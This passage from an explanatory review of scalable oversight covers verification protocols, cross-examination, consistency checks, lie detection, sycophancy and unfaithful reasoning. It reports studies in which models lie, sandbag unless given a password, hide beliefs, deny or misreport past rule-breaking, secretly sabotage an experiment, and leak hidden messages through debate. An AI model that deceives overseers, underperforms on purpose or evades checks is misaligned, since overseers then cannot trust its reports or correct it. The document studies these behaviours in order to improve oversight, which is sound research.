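The other condition is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a formula like g above whose value anyone can request at any point. The model commits to one polynomial encoding all its questions and another encoding the answers. The verifier picks a random point and uses a single oracle query to check that the two match there. As with the crossing lines, different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so one check almost always exposes a false record. Any database can be converted into such a polynomial, though the overseer needs a trustworthy source for its values. This protocol is of little use for human judgment, because a human expert can't answer questions about points that correspond to no real case.

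In both cases the verifier must have a description of the computation, even if carrying it out would take too long. Chen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to describe in this way.

### Returning the model to an earlier state

The fingerprint is necessary because a model that receives the verifier's questions one by one could adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler way to get the same protection. Whoever runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later, much as a user can open a fresh chat and ask again.

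The model completes its record but doesn't send it. The verifier saves the model's state at this point, asks for entry 812, restores the saved state and asks for entry 4,067. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so its second answer can't depend on it. For the verifier, this is as good as a complete record that the model wrote down before the questioning began. Detectives interview suspects in separate rooms for a similar reason.

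Resetting the model between questions removes the need for cryptography, so the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. It also reduces the verifier's work. After a one-time preparation, that work depends on the length of the input and output and on the robustness of the task, but hardly at all on the size of the computation. The method still requires a robust task, and it fails if the model can store information somewhere the reset doesn't reach, such as a file or a web page.

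Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The prover had to show that most of these partial views supported a given digit. With anywhere from 256 to about 67 million views, the verifier consulted the classifier only about 76 times and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. The number of consultations hardly changes because it depends on how robust the result is, and here around 31% of the classifier's answers would have to change to alter it.

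The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but it is weak evidence about realistic oversight. The team selected 50 images with robust results and used no human judges. They acknowledge that the verifier could have settled a simple majority question without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol would become useful for tasks that process the oracle's answers further. On the largest tasks, the prover took about 60 times as long as running them directly would have taken, and the team did not count the work of saving and restoring a real model.

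### A second model as cross-examiner

In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate in which one model cross-examines another. The first model works through a long computation and reports a probability for the outcome of each step. The second can stop it at any step by declaring that probability inaccurate. The overseer then checks only that step, by collecting repeated human judgments about it, and the model that was right about the step wins.

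The overseer no longer has to find the error, but settling the disputed step may take many samples. The protocol requires 192d² log 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up and K measures how strongly small errors in the steps affect the result. For K = 1, that is about 20 million samples (using the natural logarithm). This figure comes from a worst-case proof, and experiments are needed to measure how well real judges do in debates.

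*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) identifies a further limit. The rules tolerate small inaccuracies in each report, so the first model can shift its reports slightly to convey something the overseer never asked about, and still win with a correct verdict. Even if each round reveals very little, the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In a debate held in ordinary language, a model might argue correctly that a bridge design is safe while choosing which true evidence to present so that a rival engineering firm looks careless.

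Holland and colleagues reduce the problem by having the cross-examiner also look for deviations that persist over several rounds, which gives the verifier more work. Their analysis covers a mathematical model of debate and one kind of hidden message. Such a message does not directly threaten the labels an overseer produces, since the verdict on the bridge is still right, but it would do harm later if the overseer carried the planted impression into other judgments.

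### A verifier who makes mistakes

All these protocols assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly, and those of Chen and colleagues use the human's judgments to define a correct answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) makes the human the verifier and allows for human error.

The running example is a conference organizer who must decide whether a schedule written by a language model is free of conflicts. The organizer can ask for the details of any requirement, such as whether Lee can attend both of her sessions. If her keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and her panel starts at 10:15, the check fails and the organizer rejects the schedule. If the check passes, the organizer gains some evidence and moves on to another requirement. The organizer accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects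 it if the permitted number of rounds runs out first. Persuasive explanations don't count as evidence, because an explanation can be plausible without being checkable.

The value of a passed check depends on two numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person executes correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person does execute it correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

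q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20.

By the soundness theorem, the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. The proof treats the evidence as a gambler's stake that grows with each passed check and drops to zero after a failed one. If the claim is false, the odds never favour the gambler, so someone who starts with £1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

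The completeness theorem gives a minimum probability that the person accepts a true claim. This minimum is the product of c × a over all the rounds needed to reach the threshold, where a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate answer. Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent.

If each check catches a false claim half the time and the person makes no mistakes, the evidence doubles each time the claim passes a check and exceeds 20 at the fifth. A false claim has a (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%, chance of passing all five. If the person executes each check correctly 99% of the time, a true claim passes all five with a probability of 95% (0.99⁵). At 90% accuracy per check, that probability falls to 59%. The table applies the theorems to reviews of different lengths, assuming that the model always answers adequately.

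| Checks | False claims accepted at 99% reliability (at most) | True claims accepted at 99% reliability (at least) | False claims accepted at 90% reliability (at most) | True claims accepted at 90% reliability (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.9% | 97.0% | 16.6% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 95.1% | 5.0% | 59.0% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 93.2% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.4% | 0.3% | 34.9% |

Reviews with more checks accept fewer false claims but also reject more true ones. Suppose a reviewer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. At 99% reliability, any number of checks from 5 to 10 meets both targets. At 90% reliability, no number does, because bringing the risk of accepting a false claim below 5% takes six checks, which lowers the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims to 53%. The theorems cover only a rule that stops at the first failed check, whereas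 a real reviewer would probably repeat a failed check before rejecting a claim.

Extra checks can also make each check less reliable, because they divide the reviewer's attention. Zhang and colleagues explore this with a claim about the product of two 20 × 20 matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying them directly takes 15,600 small operations. The reviewer can instead multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random string of zeros and ones and compare the results. Each test exposes a wrong product at least half the time, and five tests take 11,700 operations.

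Under the assumptions made about human effort, the single large check could accept a false claim 6.2% of the time, while the five small checks keep that risk to 3.3% and still accept at least 91% of true claims. But these assumptions are illustrative, and halving the assumed mental load of the large check lowers its risk to 3.4%.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the reviewer could also run the random tests on a finished answer, without any conversation. The advantage in this example comes from breaking up the work and choosing the tests at random. They don't settle whether a live exchange adds anything beyond the same evidence in writing, so the example offers little support for the idea that static labelling holds overseers back.

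### How many random checks are enough

Random checks work well when errors are common. If a tenth of the items on a list are wrong, 29 random draws have just under a 5% chance (0.9²⁹) of missing every error. The reviewer must also be careful, because one who judges each item correctly 99% of the time has only about a 75% chance of passing a completely correct list on all 29 checks.

If one item in a list of 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who picks items at random needs about 3,000 draws to cut the risk of missing it to 5%, because many draws repeat earlier ones. Checking every item once would be quicker. Even without repeats, the reviewer would have to check 950 of the 1,000 items to reach the same 5% risk.

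The conference schedule has this problem. With ten sessions, it has 100 requirements, and a bad schedule may violate only one. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organizer needs 332 passed checks for a 5% risk and a reviewer who is 90% reliable. A correct schedule would almost never pass them all, since 0.9³³² is less than one in a trillion.

An organizer might do better by following up on suspicious answers, and the theorems allow this if the organizer also makes random checks with a fixed probability in each round. However, questions prompted by the conversation don't count toward the guarantee, because the model may have influenced them. If only a fifth of the rounds are random, the number of checks the model must pass rises from 332 to 1,663. A shrewd reviewer might find the conflict on the second question, but the theorems can't guarantee this because it depends on skill.

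### Simulations with language models

Zhang and colleagues tested a looser version of this questioning with language models in both roles. One model, the prover, answered a question and supplied claims in support. The other, the verifier, challenged the weakest parts, then accepted or rejected the answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from 513 multiple-choice questions in the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

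| Questions | Prover | Verifier | False answers accepted | True answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
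| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Haiku separated true answers from false ones quite well on GPQA Diamond but not at all on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones. It may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims, and may have challenged only what it partly understood. If so, questioning failed where the verifier was weakest. The comparison between model pairs is less informative because both the prover and the verifier differ between pairs.

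In another test on GPQA Diamond, the team instructed Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When the instructions also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%), a difference that could be due to chance. These rates are encouraging, but the team tried only two sets of instructions, whereas the theorems cover every possible strategy.

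The simulations don't test the theorems, because the verifiers used no evidence threshold and chose their own challenges, which had no known chance of catching a false claim. The simulations also can't show how reliably people would carry out the checks. Zhang and colleagues propose a study in which people review the same claims in three ways: all at once, in small checks with the evidence laid out in advance, or in small checks with evidence from the model on request. Comparing the last two would show how much live questioning adds.

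### Which oversight tasks qualify

The guarantees apply to a task if its claims are definitely true or false, the checks have a known chance of exposing a false claim, and the overseer can carry out the checks reliably. Large numerical calculations can meet all three conditions. So can mathematical proofs in a formal language, because a proof assistant (a program that verifies each logical step) does the checking. The overseer still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

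A weak questioner can also check bulk work against fixed records if the claim is about an error rate. Suppose a model extracts 50,000 figures from company accounts and claims that hardly any are wrong. If a tenth of them are wrong, comparing 29 random figures with the accounts will probably turn up at least one error. The overseer doesn't need to know accounting, only how to find a figure in a document. Sampling is almost useless for checking a claim that every figure is right, because a single error would make the claim false and a small sample would probably miss it.

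This excludes many of the claims that matter most for safety, such as whether a contract has one ruinous clause. Zhang and colleagues set aside claims about how a program behaves on every input. They also exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgments, where there is no settled truth, and cases where the evidence isn't available. A model's advice on which research project to pursue probably falls outside the theory too, since nobody can write down the computation that would produce the right answer.

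The medical example from Bowman and colleagues falls in between. A patient could check whether a study the model cites exists and reports the figure the model gives. But nobody knows how likely any list of such checks is to expose bad advice, because the advice may rest on accurate citations of research that later work has overturned.

An overseer could use random checks on the million lines of code that Burns and colleagues describe to test a claim that nearly all the functions match their written specifications, if each comparison is simple enough. Random checks are not suited to testing the claim that the code is safe to run, because one line can make that claim false and nobody has a complete list of requirements to sample from.

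## Cross-examination and tests of consistency

Random checks need a list of items to draw from and a record to check them against. For most claims an overseer has neither, but can still compare the model's answers with one another. In cross-examination, the overseer asks several questions and looks for answers that contradict each other or known facts, because a contradiction can expose a false claim.

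Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, quote a language model's claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners, when it has six. When a second model asked about the number of vertices, the first again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each, which is the correct description of a cube.

The second model had only asked for the claim again. Repeating a question can show that an answer changes, which suggests a guess, but a model that has mixed up two solids will give the same wrong answer every time. Asking for clarification, such as what the model means by a vertex, wouldn't have helped either, because a model can define the word correctly even when its count is wrong.

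A cross-examiner would check a model's answer about the number of vertices in a solid by asking about its edges and faces. For any solid with flat faces and no holes or dents, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2. Suppose the model says, in answer to separate questions, that an octahedron has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 8 faces. Then 8 − 12 + 8 = 4, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The overseer can be sure of this without knowing any of the true numbers, but the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong.

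Agreement between a model's answers is much weaker evidence than a contradiction. A model that consistently confuses the octahedron with the cube will say that an octahedron has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces. These numbers satisfy Euler's formula, because 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but the vertex and face counts are wrong. An overseer who knows that the octahedron is named for its eight faces would catch the mistake at once.

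### Forms of cross-examination

An overseer can turn each option of a multiple-choice question into a true-or-false question and ask it in a fresh conversation. For example, the overseer might ask whether an octahedron has 6 vertices, then separately whether it has 8, 10 or 12. Only one option can be true, so if the model accepts both 6 and 8, at least one of those answers is false. In a single conversation, a model that had already accepted 8 could simply reject the other options to stay consistent. A model that answers by tossing a coin still has a 25% chance of accepting exactly one of four options, but only about a 1% chance of accepting exactly one of ten.

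Asking for consequences of the claim, as with the edges and faces, works for more subjects, but the conflicts are often less clear-cut. Suppose a model claims that a patient can safely take two medicines together. In answer to other questions, it names the enzyme that breaks down the first medicine and lists the same enzyme among those the second one blocks. These answers give the overseer a reason to doubt the claim and something specific to ask about, but they don't strictly contradict it, because the combination might still be safe at a low dose.

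The order of the questions also matters. If the overseer asks about the enzymes before asking whether the combination is safe, the model has no verdict to defend when it supplies the facts. *IUQ* (2026) uses the reverse order, questioning the model after it has given a long answer. A program takes the claims in that answer, has the model answer questions about them outside the original text, and then has the model estimate how far the new answers contradict the claims.

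Finally, the overseer can question separate copies of the model, none of which sees the others' answers. Guan and colleagues get a formal guarantee from this separation in their rewinding protocol, but questioning in ordinary language has no such guarantee. The overseer can also question the copies under different conditions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's statements under pressure to lie with the beliefs it expresses without that pressure.

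### Catching a superhuman chess engine in a contradiction

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) present a general test for contradictions. They look for questions related in a way that forces a relation between the true answers. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. When a model's answers violate the required relation, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows the right answers.

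The team tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which was already far better than any human player. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No person can reliably correct these ratings, but a beginner can see that certain pairs of positions must have the same rating. For example, when a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who is winning. The table shows how often Leela's ratings differed within such pairs.

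| Change that should not affect the rating | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.1 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

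Large contradictions were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then rated Black's chances at 0% after that move was played. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions before each rating reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search algorithm that looked for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so the choice of questions matters here too.

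The team also found inconsistencies on questions whose answers were unknown for other reasons. GPT-4 forecast that some sporting records would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, was sometimes more likely to grant bail to a suspect who had committed more crimes.

Every strict contradiction of this kind reveals a real error. The method can still miss any number of errors, because it can't detect a misjudgment that Leela makes consistently. On average, though, consistency is a useful sign of correctness. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) added neutral, on-topic context to tasks and measured how much the answers shifted. Across 26 models and six benchmarks, answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct.

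A program generated and compared the chess positions, with no human asking questions. Researchers could therefore add similar checks to a weak-to-strong experiment and still label every case without a live questioner. Any advantage specific to interactive questioning must come from choosing each question based on the last answer.

### One language model questions another

Cohen and colleagues tested cross-examination between two language models. One model, the examinee, made a factual claim in answer to a question. The other, the examiner, asked questions about the claim and could ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds. It then declared the claim correct or incorrect. The examiner was given only instructions, with no reference works or training for the task.

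In the cleanest comparison, GPT-3 was both examiner and examinee, so the examiner knew nothing that the examinee didn't. The team ran each examination three times, took the majority verdict, and compared the results with those from asking GPT-3 once whether it was sure of its claim. The table covers up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | False claims caught by "Are you sure?" | False claims caught by cross-examination | Share of claims rejected in cross-examination that were false |
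|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 17.9% | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 19.8% | 72.1% | 83.1% |
| Natural Questions | 20.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| PopQA | 22.7% | 71.4% | 82.2% |

Cross-examination caught three to four times as many false claims as asking "Are you sure?", and its rejections were at least as reliable. The published figures imply that the examiner also rejected about 5% of the true claims on LAMA and about 20% on PopQA, where GPT-3 was wrong more than half the time.

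Some of the apparent benefit of live questioning may come from repeating the examination rather than from the follow-up questions. Cohen and colleagues report that the share of false claims caught fell by 6 to 10% without follow-up questions, but they compare this shortened version with the majority verdict of three full examinations. Against a single full examination, the shortened version did almost as well on three of the four datasets. On TriviaQA, for instance, an overall score combining the two kinds of accuracy in the table was 72.1 for a single full examination and 71.1 without follow-ups.

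The experiment also didn't include an examiner that knew less than the examinee. In the other pairings, ChatGPT questioned either itself or LLaMA-7B, a weaker model. The examiner's knowledge matters because it has to recognize which answers conflict. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the weaker model Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Sonnet 4.6 on very hard questions and couldn't separate true answers from false ones at all.

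When cross-examination failed, it was usually in the same way as in the octahedron example. In a sample of 96 examinations, the examinee gave at least one wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, and in about half of those where the examiner caught one. Wrong answers that agree with a false claim evidently make the examiner more likely to accept it. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the examinee had learned sets of false facts that were consistent with each other.

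### When a challenge changes a correct answer

The natural question "Are you sure?" isn't strictly cross-examination, because it doesn't ask for anything that could conflict with the model's claim. It also signals to the model that someone doubts the answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that in an early study of ten models and seven tasks by Laban and colleagues, the question alone made the models change their answers 46% of the time.

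*Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that commercial assistants often adopt a user's view. They traced this partly to raters who reward agreement, so training on human ratings may contribute to it.

A changed answer would still be useful evidence if models changed wrong answers much more often than right ones. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that they had trained to do badly at mathematics unless a password was present. After a simulated user replied, the model conceded error on 77% of its wrong solutions and 40% of its right ones. At these rates, if 80% of a model's solutions were right, about two-thirds of its concessions would be about correct solutions.

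Newer studies suggest that no single figure describes how models respond. Huang and Zhang's *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports about 760,000 replays with eleven frontier models. Each replay contained a question, the model's answer and one scripted line from a user. The team compared it with an otherwise identical replay without that line, to exclude changes that would have happened anyway. Where a question had a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A single rate of changed answers would not distinguish these behaviours. Wording also mattered, since the models most affected by a line asserting the opposite answer were not generally those most affected by a line that merely challenged them.

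In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), even a challenge that contained no information helped models correct themselves, provided they could reason before answering. *Not One Belief* found that, on short factual questions, such challenges led models to abandon correct answers, and neither challenges nor repeated questions led them to correct wrong ones. These findings may be compatible, because a model can redo a calculation but can't work out a date of birth it never learned.

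The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat a changed answer as proof of error, but a weak reason to reject cross-examination. Asking how many faces an octahedron has doesn't reveal any doubt about an earlier claim about its vertices, and in a fresh conversation the model doesn't see that claim at all. An overseer who wants to challenge the model directly should let it reason first, and should examine the reasons for any changes rather than count them. A model that never gives way isn't more trustworthy either. *Certainty robustness* (2026) treats both stubbornness and undue deference as failures.

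### A liar with a consistent story

A model that intends to mislead poses a different problem, since it can prepare for questions. Human liars often contradict themselves because they forget what they invented or fail to think it through. A strong model could work out what its false claim implies and answer accordingly.

Separating copies of the model gives less protection than separating human suspects. Suspects who haven't agreed on a detail will probably invent different ones, but copies of a model share their training and may follow the same rule, such as answering every question as if the solid were a cube. Their answers will then agree even though neither copy has seen the other's.

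Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, tried to detect a model's lies by asking it about other things. They counted a false answer as a lie if the model gave the right answer when asked in the ordinary way. After a suspected lie, they asked 48 yes-or-no questions, resetting the conversation after each one. Some questions were about lying, some were about plain facts, and some had no right answer, such as a request to pick yes or no at random. A simple statistical classifier, trained on lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, estimated from the 48 replies whether the model had lied.

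The classifier's score is the probability that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored between 0.94 and 1.0 on four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie. It scored 0.76 on role-played situations where the model had a motive to lie but no instruction to, such as selling a phone with a short battery life. Direct questions worked much less well. GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?", and it reaffirmed its lies in over 80% of cases when asked various follow-up questions.

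*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports a much worse result from a more demanding test. The team trained 13 models to hide something specific. One assumed that the user was a woman but denied having any idea of the user's gender, and another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English. The team kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning gave a clear sign that it knew the truth. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. With 50 unrelated questions, the median balanced accuracy was 0.85 for models merely instructed to lie and 0.50, no better than guessing, for the trained models.

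The two studies' results may differ because the unrelated questions detect whether a model is likely to keep lying, and a model with one secret can keep it without lying about anything else. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that their classifier's score closely tracked how likely the model was to lie again in its next answers. Training wasn't the whole explanation, because the unrelated questions also did little better than chance when Cooney and colleagues used instructions to produce the same secret about gender.

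Asking the trained models "did you lie?" and measuring their internal activity as they answered still gave some accuracy, at 0.65. Another model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the team had selected for lies visible in that reasoning. An overseer who can see only the answers could use neither method.

#### Asking a copy to judge the answer

A model may judge a statement more honestly when it doesn't have to defend it. Wang and colleagues quoted answers back to the model that wrote them and asked whether they contained falsehoods. On the scale Pacchiardi and colleagues used, this averaged 0.82 across five settings, some with ordinary Claude models and some with models trained to lie. The best method they found, which first trained the model to be honest on unrelated examples, reached 0.88. Quoting the answer generally worked better than asking about it in a follow-up question.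 The models trained to lie had not learned to defend their lies in other settings, so a more thoroughly trained model might conceal them better.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, also found, in 12 settings designed to make models lie, that models detected lies better when asked about an AI in a transcript than when asked about themselves. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, but Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the type of lie and the wording, and smaller models were close to chance. Training Gemma to answer "did you lie?" raised its score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in its training data, but only to 0.70–0.75 on other types.

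Some models picked an answer because of a star printed beside it, then justified the choice with arguments about the subject. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that these models may not have been concealing the star's influence, because the part of the process that writes the justification may have no access to it. If so, no question about a model's reasons could reveal that influence, even if the model was honest.

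#### What happens when evaluators ask afterwards

Recent models sometimes deny what they have done and sometimes disclose it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a collection of its findings, reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, like other models, sometimes denies its previous actions. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), open-weight models that had broken a rule often gave a false report of it, even with the record of their actions in front of them, and the way they misreported it differed between model families. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment and disclosed this only when asked directly about its work.

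GPT-3.5 never admitted a lie, but some newer models evidently do when asked directly. The improvement doesn't always follow model size. Hopkins and colleagues found that larger models generally lied less often, but GPT-OSS-120B lied in 41.7% of cases and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 25.6%.

Training can also make questioning more productive. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), an ordinary model with a hidden objective almost always denied having one when interrogated. A version trained to report on itself often admitted having one, even when it refused to give details. This helps an overseer only if the developer can do this training before the model has learned to resist it.

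Cross-examination won't expose a model that misleads only through its choice of true statements, as in the debate about the bridge, because its answers will agree with each other and with the facts. *Telling FIBS* (2026) explicitly excludes misleading but true statements from the falsehoods it tries to detect.

### Choosing a question that a false claim will fail

A useful question has an answer that is more likely to go wrong if the claim is false than if it is true. The overseer must also be able to notice when it goes wrong, either from a conflict with another answer or from a known fact. In terms of odds,

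odds that the claim is false, after a conflict = odds before × (chance of a conflict if the claim is false ÷ chance of a conflict if the claim is true)

Suppose one claim in five is false, and a question produces a conflict for 40% of false claims and 5% of true ones. A conflict then multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 8, from 1:4 to 2:1, which is a 67% chance. Wang and colleagues found that a challenge made the model back down on 77% of false claims and 40% of true ones. At those rates, backing down multiplies the odds by only about 1.9, which raises the chance that the claim is false from 20% to 32%.

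Passing the better question is much weaker evidence than failing it. If no conflict appears, the chance that the claim is false falls only from 20% to about 14%. More questions lower it further if each could reveal a false claim in a different way. The same confusion between the octahedron and the cube would affect all ten rewordings of the question about vertices, so the tenth would add almost nothing to the first.

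The most promising questions for catching a lying model are those where its hidden belief changes the answer but it doesn't recognize the subject as sensitive. The model that hid its belief about the user's gender had a prepared denial for the direct question. But when the user asked it to translate a first-person account of a trip to the bakery into French, it wrote "je suis allée", the form for a female speaker. One translation is weak evidence, because an honest model also has to pick a form. A long run of feminine forms in fresh conversations would be hard to explain unless the model believed the user was female.

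These questions are difficult for an overseer to use. The overseer has to suspect that the secret is gender and know that French grammar will reveal it. For the octahedron, the overseer needs the formula that connects vertices, edges and faces. Someone who knows neither the answer nor the formula could ask the model for the formula, but would then have to trust the model about both the formula and the numbers.

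## Asking the model to explain itself

An overseer who doesn't know which question would expose a mistake can still ask the model why its answer is right. This takes no knowledge of the subject, and the reply may contain the fact or formula the overseer was missing. The reply's usefulness depends on three properties that can occur separately. An explanation is plausible if it persuades the reader, faithful if it describes how the model produced the answer, and checkable if the reader can test its content.

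Suppose a model is asked whether 8,051 is prime and guesses that it isn't, because nearly four in five odd numbers of about that size aren't. It could explain its answer in several ways.

| Explanation | Plausible? | Faithful? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I tried every prime up to 89 and one of them divides it." | Yes | No | Only by repeating the work |
| "I guessed, since most odd numbers of this size aren't prime." | Not very | Yes | Not for this number |
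| "83 × 97 = 8,051." | Yes | No | Yes, with one multiplication |

The model looked for the two factors only after it had answered, so it did not use them to produce the answer. An overseer with a calculator can still accept the answer with complete confidence. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency", because the overseer can check the claim without access to the model's internal state.

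However, the overseer can't learn anything about the model's habits from the factors. If the overseer asks about 8,053 next, the same guess will be wrong, because 8,053 is prime. Only the faithful explanation would have let the overseer anticipate this. Overseers need faithfulness when their question is about the model rather than the answer. For example, testing a medicine can't show whether the model recommended it because of the evidence or because the user seemed to want it.

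### How often stated reasons leave out the real one

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines a model's reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning the model writes down. When the reasoning is unfaithful, the prompt can affect the answer directly, and the written reasoning may look sensible even though it didn't produce the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that the user favours option C. When the model follows the hint, they check whether it acknowledges doing so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a 2025 Anthropic study, which tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. It also cites later work on models that settle on an answer early and then keep writing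 out reasoning.

These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the two texts can differ sharply. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. The rates for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale were 97.8% and 5.3%. Both were among the three most extreme models. An overseer who read only their answers would almost never have learned about the hint. Overseers often can't read the full reasoning, however. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) left out GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash because their developers release only summaries of it.

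The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* scored faithfulness with two automated methods, which gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. On hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the methods differed by 43 percentage points. Comparisons between studies that use different scoring methods therefore mean little, although a gap as wide as 93% to zero is unlikely to come from scoring alone.

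An overseer who suspects a particular influence on a model's answer, such as a hint in the prompt, can test for it without relying on the model's explanation. Asking the same question in fresh conversations, with and without the hint, shows whether the hint changes the answer. This doesn't help with influences the overseer hasn't thought of, where a faithful explanation would be most useful.

### Explanations that persuade people of errors

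In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how plausible explanations affect people's judgments. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, which drew on the same paragraphs. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and a fifth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

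| What participants saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, the explanation raised participants' accuracy from 59% to 74%. The paragraphs raised it to 73%, but participants took 2.5 minutes per claim with them, compared with one minute with the explanation. However, participants given a wrong explanation did worse than those with no help.

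Participants who read the explanations also scored slightly lower (74%) than they would have by copying ChatGPT's verdict every time (78%). If the explanations had let them recognize every wrong verdict, they would have kept the 78% and got about half of the remaining claims right by themselves, for a total of about 89%. The gap between 74% and 89% roughly measures how far the explanations fell short of being checkable.

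People who rejected a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT denied a claim about where the judge Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it. A model that writes more carefully would leave fewer such clues.

### When an explanation helps

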